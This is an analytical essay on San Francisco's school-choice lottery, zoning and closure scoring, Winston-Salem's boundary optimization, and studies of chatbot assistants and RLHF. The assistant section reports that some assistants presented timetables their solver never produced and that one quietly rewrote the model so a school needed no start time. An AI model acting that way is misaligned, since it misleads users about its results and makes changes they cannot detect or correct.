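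The last assumption behind the system is that families will understand the procedure and accept its results. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood it. Many people believed it was mostly random, and one parent said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Some had heard they should list as many schools as possible, and others that listing only two would improve their chances at those two. The second piece of advice is wrong under deferred acceptance, but nobody outside the district could easily have checked whether it was wrong under the algorithm used until 2018, because the published description was vague. Some of the gaming that Robertson and colleagues treat as a misunderstanding may therefore have been reasonable.

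Parents who disliked their result could enter later rounds. One parent got the same school again with no explanation and began to doubt that following the rules would ever work. Reddit users recommended options that are easier for people with time or money: going to the enrollment office repeatedly, staying on waiting lists until ten days into the school year, or leaving the public schools.

The interviews are good evidence that the system baffled even well-educated parents. Everyone who gave their background lived in a household with at least one college degree. But the researchers acknowledge that only one of them reported a low income and none was Black, so the interviews are much weaker evidence about the families the district most wanted to help. The applications are the best evidence about those families.

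### What a first choice was worth

By the usual measure, the CTIP1 priority worked very well. 96 percent of the children who had it got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of other children. But Robertson and colleagues also looked at the schools these children attended.

| | Third graders meeting the state's English standard |
|---|---|
| Average school in the CTIP1 children's neighborhoods | 31.6% |
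| Average school that CTIP1 children attended | 45.0% |
| Average school that other children attended | 57.2% |

Choice appears to have closed about half of the gap between the schools in these children's neighborhoods and the schools other children attended. About three-quarters of the children with priority enrolled outside the CTIP1 tracts. Nearly all of them got the school their families ranked first, so a stronger priority could hardly have closed the rest of the gap for them.

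A year earlier, Robertson and Salehi (2020) had used San Francisco in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* to argue that satisfying people's preferences can work against justice when the options are scarce and unequal. Their argument extended beyond schools. Some researchers had proposed designing algorithms by collecting and combining the preferences of the people affected, and Robertson and Salehi doubted that this gives people enough of a say.

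Suppose a family without a car lives around the corner from a weak school and four miles from a strong one that no bus serves. The family ranks the weak school first and gets it. The district records a first choice, although the family would have picked the strong school if there had been a bus, and might have preferred a better school nearby to both. Families can't express either preference on the form, because they can only rank the schools as they are.

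A family that finds every available option bad can submit a short list or none, but this doesn't help, because the district then designates the nearest school with space, which may be the one the family was trying to avoid.

The African American Parent Advisory Council asked for strong programs in underserved neighborhoods, with protected access for the children who live there, which families could not request by ranking schools. It criticized the district for making those children leave their communities to find a good school. It also warned that Black students still faced racism in diverse classrooms, which gives some families a reason to avoid schools with high test scores.

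Robertson and Salehi point out that this kind of algorithm treats giving every family its first choice as the ideal result. Even that result would have left San Francisco's schools heavily segregated, because families of different races and incomes ranked different schools. The algorithm could therefore give more families their first choice without bringing the district any closer to its goal of reducing segregation.

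One proposal would let families say how much they value things like distance or a language program, instead of ranking schools. This would save time, but it wouldn't help a family without a car, whose answer would show only that distance matters a great deal. Other proposals, such as letting families help decide the order of the priorities or use simulations to discuss the system's goals together, are more promising. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed officials that putting neighborhood children ahead of children from low-scoring areas would make access less equal. The district rejected the change, partly because of this result.

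### Weak priorities or a bad method?

Kasman's simulation also supports the best reply to Robertson and Salehi, which is that a matching algorithm applies whatever priorities policymakers give it. If the results are unjust, the priorities may be too weak or the schools too unequal, and abolishing the algorithm would not fix either problem.

San Francisco's priority was a loose proxy for disadvantage. It went to about 15 percent of applicants in 2017. Only 53 percent of Black applicants and fewer than a third of Hispanic applicants lived in the qualifying tracts. Allman and colleagues add that in a gentrifying city, some of the priority goes to families it was never meant for. The district could have changed who received the priority without changing the algorithm.

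In *School Choice and Segregation*, Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026) worked with the school district in Oakland, across the bay, where children often get priority at popular schools near their homes. They conclude that making it easier for low-income students to get into preferred schools in richer neighborhoods could dramatically reduce segregation without reducing the overall share of students offered a school they prefer.

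### Drawing zones

The Stanford team tested both approaches for San Francisco. The 2018 resolution had set diversity, proximity and predictability as the goals for a new system. District staff proposed dividing the city into zones and letting families choose only schools within their own zone, and the team wrote a program to draw the zones.

The program builds zones out of the city's 58 attendance areas. In simplified form, it must

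maximize *y*, subject to Σ (*c*ⱼ − *n*ⱼ) · *x*(*j*, *z*) ≥ *y* for every zone *z*

where *c*ⱼ is the number of school seats in area *j*, *n*ⱼ is the number of students who live there, and *x*(*j*, *z*) is 1 if area *j* belongs to zone *z* and 0 otherwise. The sum is a zone's spare seats, so *y* is the number of spare seats in the zone that has the fewest. A map whose three zones have 40, 10 and −20 spare seats scores −20. A map with 15, 10 and 5 scores 5 and wins.

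The board considered diversity its most important goal, but in this program it is a constraint that keeps each zone's share of poor students within set limits around the district average. Other constraints keep the zones similar in size, limit the distance to a zone's center, and make each zone a single connected piece. The board insisted on compact zones even if that made them less diverse or put some children farther from school.

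The team varied the limits to produce many maps, then estimated how families would choose within each one. For this they used a statistical model fitted to the rankings families had submitted from 2014 to 2018. It gives every program a score *u* for each child, and the chance that the child's family ranks program *p* first is

*e*^*u*(*p*) / Σ *e*^*u*(*q*), summed over all the programs *q* the child could attend.

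A program in the child's attendance area scores 0.93 higher than an otherwise identical program elsewhere, which makes the family about two and a half times as likely to choose it. If the child doesn't have the CTIP1 priority, the family is about a sixteenth as likely to rank a program first when it is four miles away as when it is one mile away.

Families could still sort themselves again inside diverse zones. Zones with four to six neighborhood schools were too small to overcome neighborhood segregation, while zones with nine to eleven gave families more room to sort themselves and meant longer trips. The team settled on nine zones with six to eight schools each. It also tested reserves, which set aside seats at every school for children from three kinds of neighborhood, in proportion to their numbers in the zone.

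For comparison, the team kept citywide choice but replaced the CTIP1 priority with a broader one. The team divided children into three equal groups based on the poverty, test scores and racial makeup of their city block, and gave the most disadvantaged group priority at every school.

### What each design was predicted to do

The team simulated each design 100 times with 4,772 kindergarten applicants, after excluding children who had turned down a first-choice place. In the table, a high-poverty school is one where the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunches is more than 15 percent above the district average.

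| | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones with reserves | Citywide choice, new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children at high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Black children only | 26% | 16% | 20% | 9% |
| Latino children only | 29% | 26% | 9% | 11% |
| Average distance to school (miles) | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Got one of their top three choices | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |
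| Sent over 3 miles to a school they ranked fifth or lower | 4% | 5% | 6% | 10% |

The last column strongly supports the reply to Robertson and Salehi. New priorities cut the concentration of minority children in high-poverty schools by more than half, even though the kind of algorithm was the same and families still wanted different schools. Segregated preferences do not have to produce segregated schools, because the priorities determine which applicants get into the popular ones.

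But children from better-off neighborhoods would have been worse off. The share with a top-three choice would have fallen from 76 to 51 percent, and the share sent more than three miles to a school they had ranked fifth or lower would have risen from 5 to 19 percent. Their families are also the most able to leave. Nearly 20 percent of families in the lottery already end up at private or charter schools, and the simulation does not include any further departures. If many more left, the schools would be less mixed than predicted and the district would lose funding.

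Zones with reserves kept children closer to home but gave every group less choice. The share of Black children assigned to one of their top three choices would have fallen from 94 to 57 percent, and the share of white children from 85 to 55 percent. The reserves were meant to help both Black and Latino children, but adding them to the zones had uneven effects. The share of Latino children at high-poverty schools fell greatly, while the share of Black children there rose from 16 to 20 percent. The combined figure in the first row of the table still improved because there are far more Latino children.

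Allman and colleagues concluded that the new citywide priorities might be better for keeping minority children from being concentrated in high-poverty schools, while zones with reserves might be better for keeping families from leaving. The board saw these trade-offs and, on December 8, 2020, adopted a policy based on zones with reserves. The policy's goals did not include choice, although families in the groups the district most wanted to help had said they worried about losing it.

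The policy required each zone's share of poor students to fall within 15 percent of the district average. If this means 15 percent of the average itself, as in the team's formulas, a zone's share could range from about 44 to 60 percent. If it means 15 percentage points, the share could range from 37 to 67 percent, which would permit much more segregation.

All these predictions take families' tastes as fixed. The model treats families' dislike of distant schools as a preference, though it may partly reflect the lack of buses. It also can't predict what families would choose if their nearest school improved, and the district hoped that zones would eventually bring such improvements.

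The team's final paper appeared on November 2, 2026. The economist Alvin Roth, one of the four who had advised Boston, reprints its summary in *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026). The researchers now find that citywide choice can reduce segregation even further than zones if it includes reserves and a priority based on distance, though families would find it harder to predict where their children will go. They also conclude that none of the policies is better than another in every respect.

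### From zones to neighborhood schools

The board had approved zones in principle but not a map, and the planned start date kept getting later. It was 2023–24 in Allman and colleagues' 2021 poster and 2024–25 in their later draft. Stanford's *Can Redesigning Lottery-Based School Choice Promote Diversity of Enrollment Across a City?* listed August 2026 as the expected start of the new system.

As the researchers kept working on the maps, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer found in *Optimization Meets Participation* that people often struggle to say what they want from a zone until they have seen some feasible ones, as San Francisco's officials had with start times. The paper's simulations also supported bigger zones than before. Only maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of underserved students in them, but a map with 18 small zones put many more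 children within half a mile of school.

The pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits delayed the plan, according to *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026), and the district dropped it in 2026. The district had also proposed closing schools in 2024. By October 2026 the board had ruled out an option with small zones and was considering two others. Option B guaranteed families who applied by the deadline a place at a neighborhood school and let them apply to any other school in the city. Option C guaranteed the place even to families who missed the deadline, but otherwise let families apply only to citywide programs, such as language immersion and K–8 schools.

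On October 13 the board voted 5–2 for Option C. Maxwell's *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (2026) reports that in a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72 percent had said that Option B would meet their needs and 48 percent that Option C would. At least a fifth must have said that both would. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) describes the decision as contrary to broad support among parents for citywide choice.

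Board members argued that choice favors families with the time and resources to use it, while schools in poorer neighborhoods lose students and money. Robertson and colleagues' findings support the first claim. One member, Matt Alexander, said the lottery gives some families an escape without fixing the schools they leave. The board members' argument is also a reason to treat the survey with caution, since respondents may be those who already use the lottery well.

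Neither option is likely to make schools more diverse without other changes. In 2020 the Stanford team tested a plan much like Option B, with automatic places at neighborhood schools and optional applications elsewhere, and dropped it after finding no improvement in diversity. Option C restricts movement further, so most schools would probably come to resemble their neighborhoods. Children with the CTIP1 priority could lose a lot. In 2017, children with that priority attended schools where 45 percent of third graders met the English standard, compared with 32 percent at their neighborhood schools.

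The district's answer is to invest in every neighborhood, starting with the most underserved. The African American Parent Advisory Council had asked for something similar, but its aim was good schools near home, and guaranteeing children a place nearby is much easier than making the school good. At a meeting before the vote, a parent at Guadalupe Elementary pointed to low literacy, frequent suspensions and missing staff, and asked why the district wasn't focusing on those. Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many families doubt the promised investment will work.

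The final vote is due on April 13, 2027, and the new system would start with children who enroll for 2028–29. In the meantime, the district is holding workshops. SFUSD's *Neighborhood Schools Community Workshop Registration* offers childcare and interpretation, which should help parents like those missing from the Berkeley interviews take part.

The district had not drawn any boundaries when it surveyed families, as SFUSD's *School Reorganization* (2026) told them. Families were judging a guaranteed place at a school they couldn't identify, and they are not expected to learn which school until the spring. A parent who said Option C would meet the family's needs may change their mind after seeing the map.

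## Letting the public set the weights: school closures in 2024 and boundaries in 2025

San Francisco asked families how to decide which schools to close without naming any schools. It left out similar detail two years later, when it surveyed families about neighborhood schools without showing them a map. At the time of the closure survey, the district had lost more than 4,000 students since 2013 and had room for 14,000 more, according to Gazetteer SF's *Disgruntled parents criticize SFUSD’s ‘broken’ process for choosing which schools to close*. Officials hoped to avoid closing mainly the schools of poor families, so they gave every school a score meant to reflect the public's values. The district abandoned the plan ten days after it published a list of schools. Superintendent Matt Wayne lost his job over it, according to Mission Local (2024), a local news site.

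The school district of Winston-Salem and Forsyth County, North Carolina, also used a survey to set the weights in an algorithm for redrawing school boundaries. But it then showed residents draft maps and asked what they thought.

### Twelve coins for each category

San Francisco asked people to rate a long list of criteria, then cut the list to ten measures in three categories. A second survey, which opened in April 2024, gave each person 12 imaginary coins for each category to divide among its measures. More than 9,000 people responded. The table uses the average number of coins from SFUSD's *Composite Score Primer* (2024). A measure's share of the score is its share of the category's coins times the category's weight.

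| Category and weight | Measure | Average coins | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, 50% | Distance to the three nearest similar schools | 5.0 | 21% |
| | Students in special programs | 4.4 | 18% |
| | Past lack of opportunity in students' neighborhoods | 2.6 | 11% |
| Excellence, 25% | Test scores and their growth | 4.8 | 10% |
| | School culture, from surveys | 3.9 | 8% |
| | Social and emotional skills, from surveys | 3.3 | 7% |
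| Use of resources, 25% | Applicants ranking the school in their top three | 3.9 | 8% |
| | How full the school is | 2.9 | 6% |
| | Teacher turnover | 2.6 | 5% |
| | Building condition | 2.5 | 5% |

The coins could not move weight between categories. An advisory committee and the superintendent set the category weights, according to SFUSD's *RAI Composite and Metric Scores for All Schools* (2024). This was easy to miss, and a Mission Local columnist with three children in the district described parents as dividing their coins among "equity", "access" and "excellence".

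An opinion piece in The Voice of San Francisco says that respondents ranked excellence above the other two categories, but that the committee recommended giving equity 80 percent of the score. The district settled on 50 percent. The district's primer explains that with this weight and these equity measures, a school's poverty rate and its share of Black or Latino students no longer predicted its score. Officials therefore seem to have known how the category weights would affect scores, but the people dividing the coins had no way to find out the effect of their own weights.

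To combine miles with test scores, the district standardized each measure. It subtracted the district average from a school's value and divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely schools vary. A school with a standardized distance of 1 is one standard deviation more isolated than average. The score is then

½ × equity + ¼ × excellence + ¼ × use of resources,

where each category is the sum of its standardized measures, each multiplied by its coins and divided by 12. Schools with higher scores were less likely to close.

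### What would a coin do?

Suppose everyone had moved one coin from neighborhood history to distance. A school's score would have changed by

½ × 1/12 × (standardized distance − standardized neighborhood history).

An isolated school in a historically well-off area, with values of 1 and −1, gains 0.083. A school with the opposite values loses 0.083, and a school with equal values is unaffected. So a parent could predict a coin's effect only by knowing how the school compared with every other school on both measures. The district planned to have researchers calculate the scores after it presented the criteria and weights to the board in June, well after the survey.

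The coins also set an exchange rate between measures. Averages of 5.0 coins for distance and 2.6 for neighborhood history imply that one standard deviation of distance counts as much as 1.9 standard deviations of neighborhood history. Probably no one has an opinion about what that rate should be.

The choice of weights within the excellence category may have mattered little, because moving coins between measures that rise and fall together changes few schools' positions. Philippe Marchand, a statistician with two children in the district's schools, analyzed earlier data on the website pmarchand1. He found that students' race and family disadvantage explained about 85 percent of the variation in elementary schools' test results, and that the two survey measures also tended to be lower where more students were disadvantaged.

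The measure of program access changed after survey respondents had weighted it. Marchand quotes the survey's definition as the share of students in language, special education or career programs, but the measure in the final score also counted low-income students. Some of the weight that respondents gave to programs therefore went to poverty. This may have made the score fairer, but respondents hadn't chosen it.

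Parents told Mission Local that the survey was confusing. Luis Villa, a lawyer who specializes in software copyright, said it "felt like a logic puzzle". Laura Padilla, who helped Spanish-speaking parents fill it in, got through only two surveys in half an hour.

Villa had some sympathy for the designers, who wanted a survey that parents couldn't use to save their own schools. Mission Local assumes that most parents tried to do this anyway, though nobody seems to have measured how many. The survey was hard to game because few parents could have worked out which false answers would help their school. The right ones could still have helped slightly, so honest answers weren't safe, as they are under deferred acceptance.

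The respondents also differed from the families in the schools. Gazetteer SF reports that white people gave 35 percent of the responses, while 12 percent of students were white. For Hispanic people, the figures were 14 percent and 32 percent. The district gave more weight to underrepresented racial groups. If the weights matched enrollment exactly, one Hispanic response counted almost seven times as much as one white response. But the district did not adjust for income or education, so the extra weight went to Hispanic and Black parents who had the time and patience for an online survey. The lack of adjustment could have affected the result, because the district's head of research, Ritu Khanna, told a meeting broadcast by KALW (2024), a local radio station, that underserved groups rated historical inequities much higher than others did.

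### From a score to a list

In August 2024, SFUSD (2024) described the score as a starting point for several draft plans. On October 8 the district named 13 schools. Eleven were elementary schools, some of which ran through eighth grade. These qualified if they had fewer than 260 students and a score in the lower half, according to Axios' *13 San Francisco schools facing closures* (2024). High schools qualified if they had fewer than 400 students and were not alternative schools, whatever their score. The district left out middle schools because their buildings were 90 percent full.

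These rules discarded most of the information in the score. An elementary school with 261 students stayed off the list even if it had the lowest score in the city, while a school with 259 was on the list if it scored just below the middle. The coins could change the outcome only for small schools near the middle of the ranking.

The rules also made enrollment, which counted for 6 percent of the score, a condition for closing a school. In the survey, enrollment meant how full a school was, but the cutoff was 260 students, so a school that was small by design could have every seat taken and still fall below it.

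The list did badly on equity, even though the district had given equity half of the score. Francis Pearman, a Stanford researcher whose team had calculated the scores, compared the list with 345 simulated closure plans, and 88 percent of them did better. The proposed closures would have fallen disproportionately on Black students. Displaced students would also have gone to schools that performed worse than the ones they were leaving. The score could not prevent this because none of its ten measures covered the receiving schools.

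The cutoff probably explains part of this. If scores were unrelated to poverty, requiring a low score did little to single out poor schools or protect them, so the result depended more on which schools were small. Mission Local notes that low enrollment and disadvantage often go together.

The columnist, whose children's school was on the list, called the plan less equitable than throwing darts at school names. That follows only if the 345 plans were random, and Pearman still rated the plan moderately equitable. But Pearman's audit came three days after the list, too late for the district to choose a better plan quietly.

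The district had also published the wrong scores. SFUSD apologized for this in *Centering Students in These Challenging Times* (2024) and said that the corrected scores left the list unchanged. This is plausible, since an error mattered only if it moved a small school across the middle of the ranking. The arithmetic would have been hard to check because the primer is inconsistent. One slide gives enrollment 3.9 coins instead of 2.9, and another appears to swap the weights for test scores and social skills.

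Parents also heard conflicting reasons for closing schools. Officials said that saving money was not the purpose, then claimed savings of $22 million. In September, school board members objected to a draft plan that the district showed them before finishing either the equity audit or the financial analysis. Mayor London Breed called for an immediate stop on October 15, according to SFist's *In a Political Stunner, Mayor Breed Abruptly Calls for Immediate Stop* (2024). The process ended on October 18 under a new superintendent, Maria Su, according to SFUSD's *No school closures in the 2025-26 school year* (2024).

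### 5,040 ways to close schools

In *A Sandbox for Hard Choices*, Chrzan and Pearman (2026) simulated closures in a large, unnamed district to test how much a closure plan depends on the rules behind it. The district is almost certainly San Francisco, since the score has the same components and the paper thanks Khanna.

The program puts the schools in some order and goes down the list. It closes each school that satisfies all the rules and stops when it reaches a target for savings or for surplus seats removed. The researchers varied seven design principles:

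- the longest allowed trip to a new school (five settings);
- how good the new school's academic results must be (three);
- how good its building must be (three);
- how many schools may share the displaced students (four);
- whether to close one school in every region before closing a second in any (two);
- whether to limit the share of disadvantaged groups among displaced students (two);
- the order in which to consider schools (seven).

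Combining the settings in every possible way gives 5,040 scenarios. The next table shows the average effect of some rules in standard deviations, where positive numbers are improvements. The effects in the last four rows are relative to considering schools in random order, and the others are relative to having no such rule.

| Rule | Fairness | Savings | Seats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the share of disadvantaged groups | +1.0 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
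| Spread closures across regions | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Require a new school with better academics | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Smallest schools first | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| Lowest test scores first | −0.49 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Lowest full score first | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Lowest score first, without equity measures | −0.85 | – | – |

Considering the smallest schools for closure first did worse than random order on all three outcomes. San Francisco used a cutoff instead of an ordering, so the result doesn't apply directly to its list, but it suggests that enrollment is a poor basis for choosing which schools to close. Another rule limited how many schools could share the displaced students, to keep classmates together. Its strictest version made closures less fair by 0.58 standard deviations and reduced savings by 0.50 standard deviations.

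The full score was the only ordering that improved all three outcomes, each by little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Removing the score's equity measures lowered fairness about as much as the limit on disadvantaged groups raised it. Chrzan and Pearman call the ordering the most powerful of the seven principles, but the limit on disadvantaged groups had larger average effects in their own results.

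The savings are a rough proxy, because the simulation uses about $1.1 million a year for every closed elementary school, whether it has 150 students or 500. Even so, by the same figures, closing the 13 San Francisco schools would save at most about $20 million, and probably closer to $15 million, which is less than the $22 million the district claimed.

Chrzan and Pearman did not vary the coin weights, so we can't tell how much the weights mattered. But the coin survey did not cover any of the rules with large effects, such as limiting the share of disadvantaged groups or spreading closures across regions.

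### One set of weights for a whole city

Marchand thought the search for a formula was a mistake. In Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco's *Data Talk*, he argues that no single set of weights can be fair, because people's trade-offs depend on their children's grade level and on the neighborhood. An extra mile matters more to a six-year-old who walks than to a teenager who takes the bus. It also matters more where the walk is steep or the family has no car, so a citywide average may reflect almost no one's trade-offs.

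He also complains that the plan closed several neighboring schools. The formula made this more likely because it measured each school's distance from its neighbors while they were all still open. Two schools around the corner from each other both got low scores for distance, but after one closed, the other should have scored higher. Recalculating the scores after each closure would fix this, as would a rule about regions, but no choice of weights would.

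A district could answer the first objection by giving each neighborhood its own weights. But schools' scores would then be hard to compare when deciding which to close, because they would come from different formulas. Winston-Salem tried local weights for redrawing boundaries, where they are easier to use because the program adds up the effects on all schools and doesn't have to rank them.

### Redrawing the map in Winston-Salem

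The district had not meaningfully updated its school boundaries since the 1990s. With a federal grant, it worked with university researchers to redraw the boundaries of 67 schools at once, affecting more than 50,000 students. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Two of its authors work for the district.

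The program divides the county into about 1,500 small pieces for each level of school and assigns every piece to a school. It minimizes a weighted sum of four objectives:

- driving distance, compared with the distance to students' current schools;
- the difference between each school's share of students from poorer areas and the district's share, ignoring differences under 15 percentage points;
- irregular boundaries;
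- the number of links between schools at one level and the next, since fewer links keep more classmates together.

Constraints keep schools within their capacity and prevent any student's drive from more than doubling.

Between April and December 2024, over 8,400 people answered a survey that asked them to rank six factors in choosing a school. The researchers based the weights on three of these factors: closeness to home, social and economic diversity, and staying with classmates. For each school, they calculated the share of respondents who ranked each one above the other two, and adjusted the result for race. If closeness came first in 60 percent of a school's adjusted responses, distance got a weight of 0.6 at that school.

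Respondents most often put a school's academic grade first, but the researchers left it out because a school's results and programs can change, and a map should not treat them as permanent. They also left out safety, a common theme in written comments, partly because people have used it as a coded way to talk about race. These are good reasons, but as a result the survey set weights among goals that were not most people's first concern.

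| Elementary schools | Average drive (miles) | Segregation index | Links to middle schools | Students moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current boundaries | 2.20 | 0.62 | 59 | – |
| Distance only | 2.05 | 0.59 | 90 | 19% |
| Economic balance only | 2.16 | 0.54 | 105 | 20% |
| Fewest links only | 2.20 | 0.59 | 47 | 14% |
| All four, equal weights | 2.12 | 0.57 | 63 | 16% |
| All four, survey weights | 2.12 | 0.57 | 65 | 16% |

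The segregation index is roughly the share of students from poorer areas who would have to change schools to produce an even mix. When given all four objectives, the program shortened the average drive and reduced segregation, but it split up slightly more classmates. The gains could be larger at middle schools, where pursuing economic balance alone lowered the index from 0.57 to 0.41 but moved almost a third of the students.

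These predictions assume that every child attends the assigned school, but about a third currently go elsewhere through the district's choice program. If families who dislike their new school use that program, segregation will fall by less than predicted.

Local weights answer Marchand's objection in principle, but the last two rows are nearly identical, so more than 8,000 people's rankings had almost no effect on these results. The weights could have mattered, since the rows with a single objective differ a good deal. Perhaps the survey weights were close to equal, or the differences between schools canceled out.

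### Reacting to results

People who looked at draft results changed the specification much more. After seeing some early boundaries, a district staff member asked whether the program could achieve similar gains without adding links between schools, and the researchers made this an optional constraint. Further discussions led to a constraint that kept segregation at schools from rising by more than a small margin. The researchers dropped an objective for ideal enrollment when they realized how hard the ideal was to define.

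Staff also found a mistake that nobody could have found by ranking goals. The poverty measure missed rural areas where many lower-income white students lived. A broader definition raised the share of students counted as living in poorer areas from about 40 to about 50 percent and matched the district's other records better.

These changes came from a few officials. The district later released a first set of draft maps, and residents sent more than 4,000 responses within several weeks. When Guan and colleagues wrote their paper, they had not yet analyzed these comments or revised the maps in response. Before putting any new boundaries into effect, the district also planned to estimate how many families would opt out of their assigned schools.

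Comments on a map are biased toward families whose children would have to change schools, because they have a strong reason to write in. In the elementary plan above, 84 percent of students keep their school, and their families have little reason to comment. A survey about abstract goals reduces this bias because people don't know which answer favors their own child. San Francisco's officials were right to want that, but they got it by asking a question that most people couldn't connect to any result.

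A district could keep some of the impartiality by showing families pairs of finished plans with the schools' names removed. One plan might save $3 million more, while the other displaces fewer disadvantaged students or leaves every neighborhood with a school. Their choices would show how they weigh these goals, much as San Francisco's officials discovered their own priorities by comparing start-time schedules. Chrzan and Pearman's simulation could supply thousands of such pairs.

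The district would still have to show people the real list, because a summary wouldn't show that a particular walk is dangerous or that a program depends on a particular building. Ed Parillon, a parent on San Francisco's advisory committee, argues in Gazetteer SF's *SFUSD parents deserve better* that the district should have named the likely schools at the start and talked frankly with their families. The families would probably have fought the closures anyway, but the district would have had most of a year to learn from them, instead of the month it allowed between the list and its final recommendation.

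## Asking people what AI should do, and combining the answers

When families compare finished plans, someone has to turn each reaction into a new plan, and few parents have an analyst to do that. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might be able to do it. Drossman and colleagues tested this, mostly in the summer of 2025, on a small version of San Francisco's school start-time problem.

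Language models also raise the problem of combining people's values. Their users disagree about how the models should behave, and the companies that train them have to settle those disagreements somehow.

### A school timetable as a test for chatbots

The test has ten San Francisco schools, each of which can start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. That allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, timetables. A timetable does well if it spreads students over the three times, a proxy for low bus costs, and keeps the average change in schools' start times small.

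Tests with real people are expensive and hard to repeat, so the researchers had a language model play principals, parents, administrators and transportation coordinators. Each simulated person had a hidden utility function, a formula that scores every timetable. One parent at the Ortega school wanted it to start as early as possible and had this formula:

| What the timetable achieves | Points |
|---|---|
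| Ortega starts at 7:50 | 0.252 |
| Ortega starts at 8:40 | 0.126 |
| Start times change by less than 11.5 minutes on average | 0.416 |
| Fewer than 2,500 students start at the same time | 0.332 |

The highest score any timetable can reach is 0.748, the sum of the last two rows. So the best timetable for this parent starts Ortega at 9:30, the opposite of what the parent asked for, because any earlier start would mean missing one of the two district-wide goals. An assistant that followed the request would get a worse result.

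The simulated people had to describe their wishes in ordinary language without revealing the numbers, and half were vague while the rest were precise. All of them could check a proposed timetable against their formula. Half learned only whether it was the best possible, while the others also learned which goals it met. These two splits gave four simulated people for each of the 109 formulas, or 436 in all. Each talked to eight assistants, making 3,488 conversations.

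The researchers compared four designs, each more structured than the last. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each person's score is measured as a share of the best score they could have reached, and the table gives the average.

| Assistant | Found a best timetable | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31% | 0.81 |
| Also has a description of the problem and a basic model | 50% | 0.84 |
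| Also receives results as a readable timetable | 55% | 0.88 |
| Uses four fixed tools instead of writing code | 65% | 0.93 |

When the last assistant could reply only once, it found an optimal timetable 17 percent of the time. Telling the simulated people to share everything in their first message raised that rate to 26 percent. Drossman and colleagues conclude that people discover and reveal what they want by reacting to proposals, as San Francisco's officials did with their spreadsheet.

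This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of conversation. The researchers scored the best timetable from each conversation, and the assistant solved the problem about six times per conversation. Six independent attempts with a 17 percent chance each would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time. The attempts weren't independent, since a person who was hard to satisfy on one attempt would also be hard to satisfy on the next, so conversation must have helped in other ways too. But part of the gain may come from having several tries and a reliable signal when one is right, which real parents don't have. Among the vague speakers who could learn only whether a timetable was the best, the success rate was 44 percent.

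### How the assistants failed

The general chatbot often tried timetables one by one instead of setting up an optimization problem. This works tolerably with 59,049 possibilities but wouldn't work for a whole city. Assistants that received raw output from the solver sometimes misread it and presented a timetable the solver had never produced, so the user's next comment was about the wrong timetable.

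The most serious errors came from assistants that could rewrite the model. One assistant suggested to the simulated principal of Everett Middle School that they let some schools go without a start time, to show how tightly constrained the problem was. The principal agreed, and the assistant changed the code so that another school, McCoppin, no longer needed a start time. Someone without technical training would have been unlikely to notice, much as Louisville's bus staff didn't see the contractor's changes to the district's figures until the routes arrived.

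The fixed tools prevent this kind of error. They let an assistant require or forbid a start time at a school, change the weights, and add or remove limits on objectives, but they don't let it break the rule that every school needs one start time. When the principal asked this assistant for a 9:30 start at Everett and less disruption elsewhere, it reported that the average change couldn't go below 16 minutes and offered alternatives.

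The advantage of a tailored assistant with fixed tools shrank with newer models. With GPT-3.5, its average score was 36 percent higher than the general chatbot's. The lead fell to 15 percent with GPT-4.1 and 6 percent with GPT-5. With GPT-5, the tailored assistant still found a best timetable more often, 63 percent of the time compared with 45 percent for the chatbot. But it had stopped improving, perhaps because the researchers had written its instructions for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so general chatbots may have caught up further since.

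### One person at a time

Each conversation in the study serves one person, so the Ortega parent and the Everett principal never have to agree. The researchers deliberately chose formulas that favored different timetables, so a district could give few of these 436 people their best result, no matter how well an assistant understood them. Drossman and colleagues leave interaction between stakeholders to future work.

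The simulated people also have fixed preferences. Even a concern they reveal only after seeing a timetable was in their formula from the start. Real clients' goals are less settled. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimization models for a living. Several said that clients' first requests were vague or even contradictory and took many meetings to clarify. One who worked in education found "the sheer number of stakeholders" especially challenging, a difficulty the simulation leaves out.

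*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives a reason for caution about filling this gap by simulating a whole city's parents. When language models answered survey questions in the role of 640 invented citizens, their answers differed from real people's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. GPT-6-sol was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. No model got the direction of differences between demographic groups right in even half of 110 comparisons. Drossman and colleagues wrote the preferences themselves, so their scores don't depend on such accuracy. But a district that used simulated parents to learn what real parents want would depend on it heavily.

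### How training combines people who disagree

Companies that train chatbots have to serve many people with one model. They commonly train it using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

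The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

*e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*)),

where *r* is the score. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. The formula makes sense for a single rater who sometimes makes mistakes. But if 73 percent of people firmly prefer *a* and the rest firmly prefer *b*, the data look the same, and the reward model treats the disagreement as carelessness.

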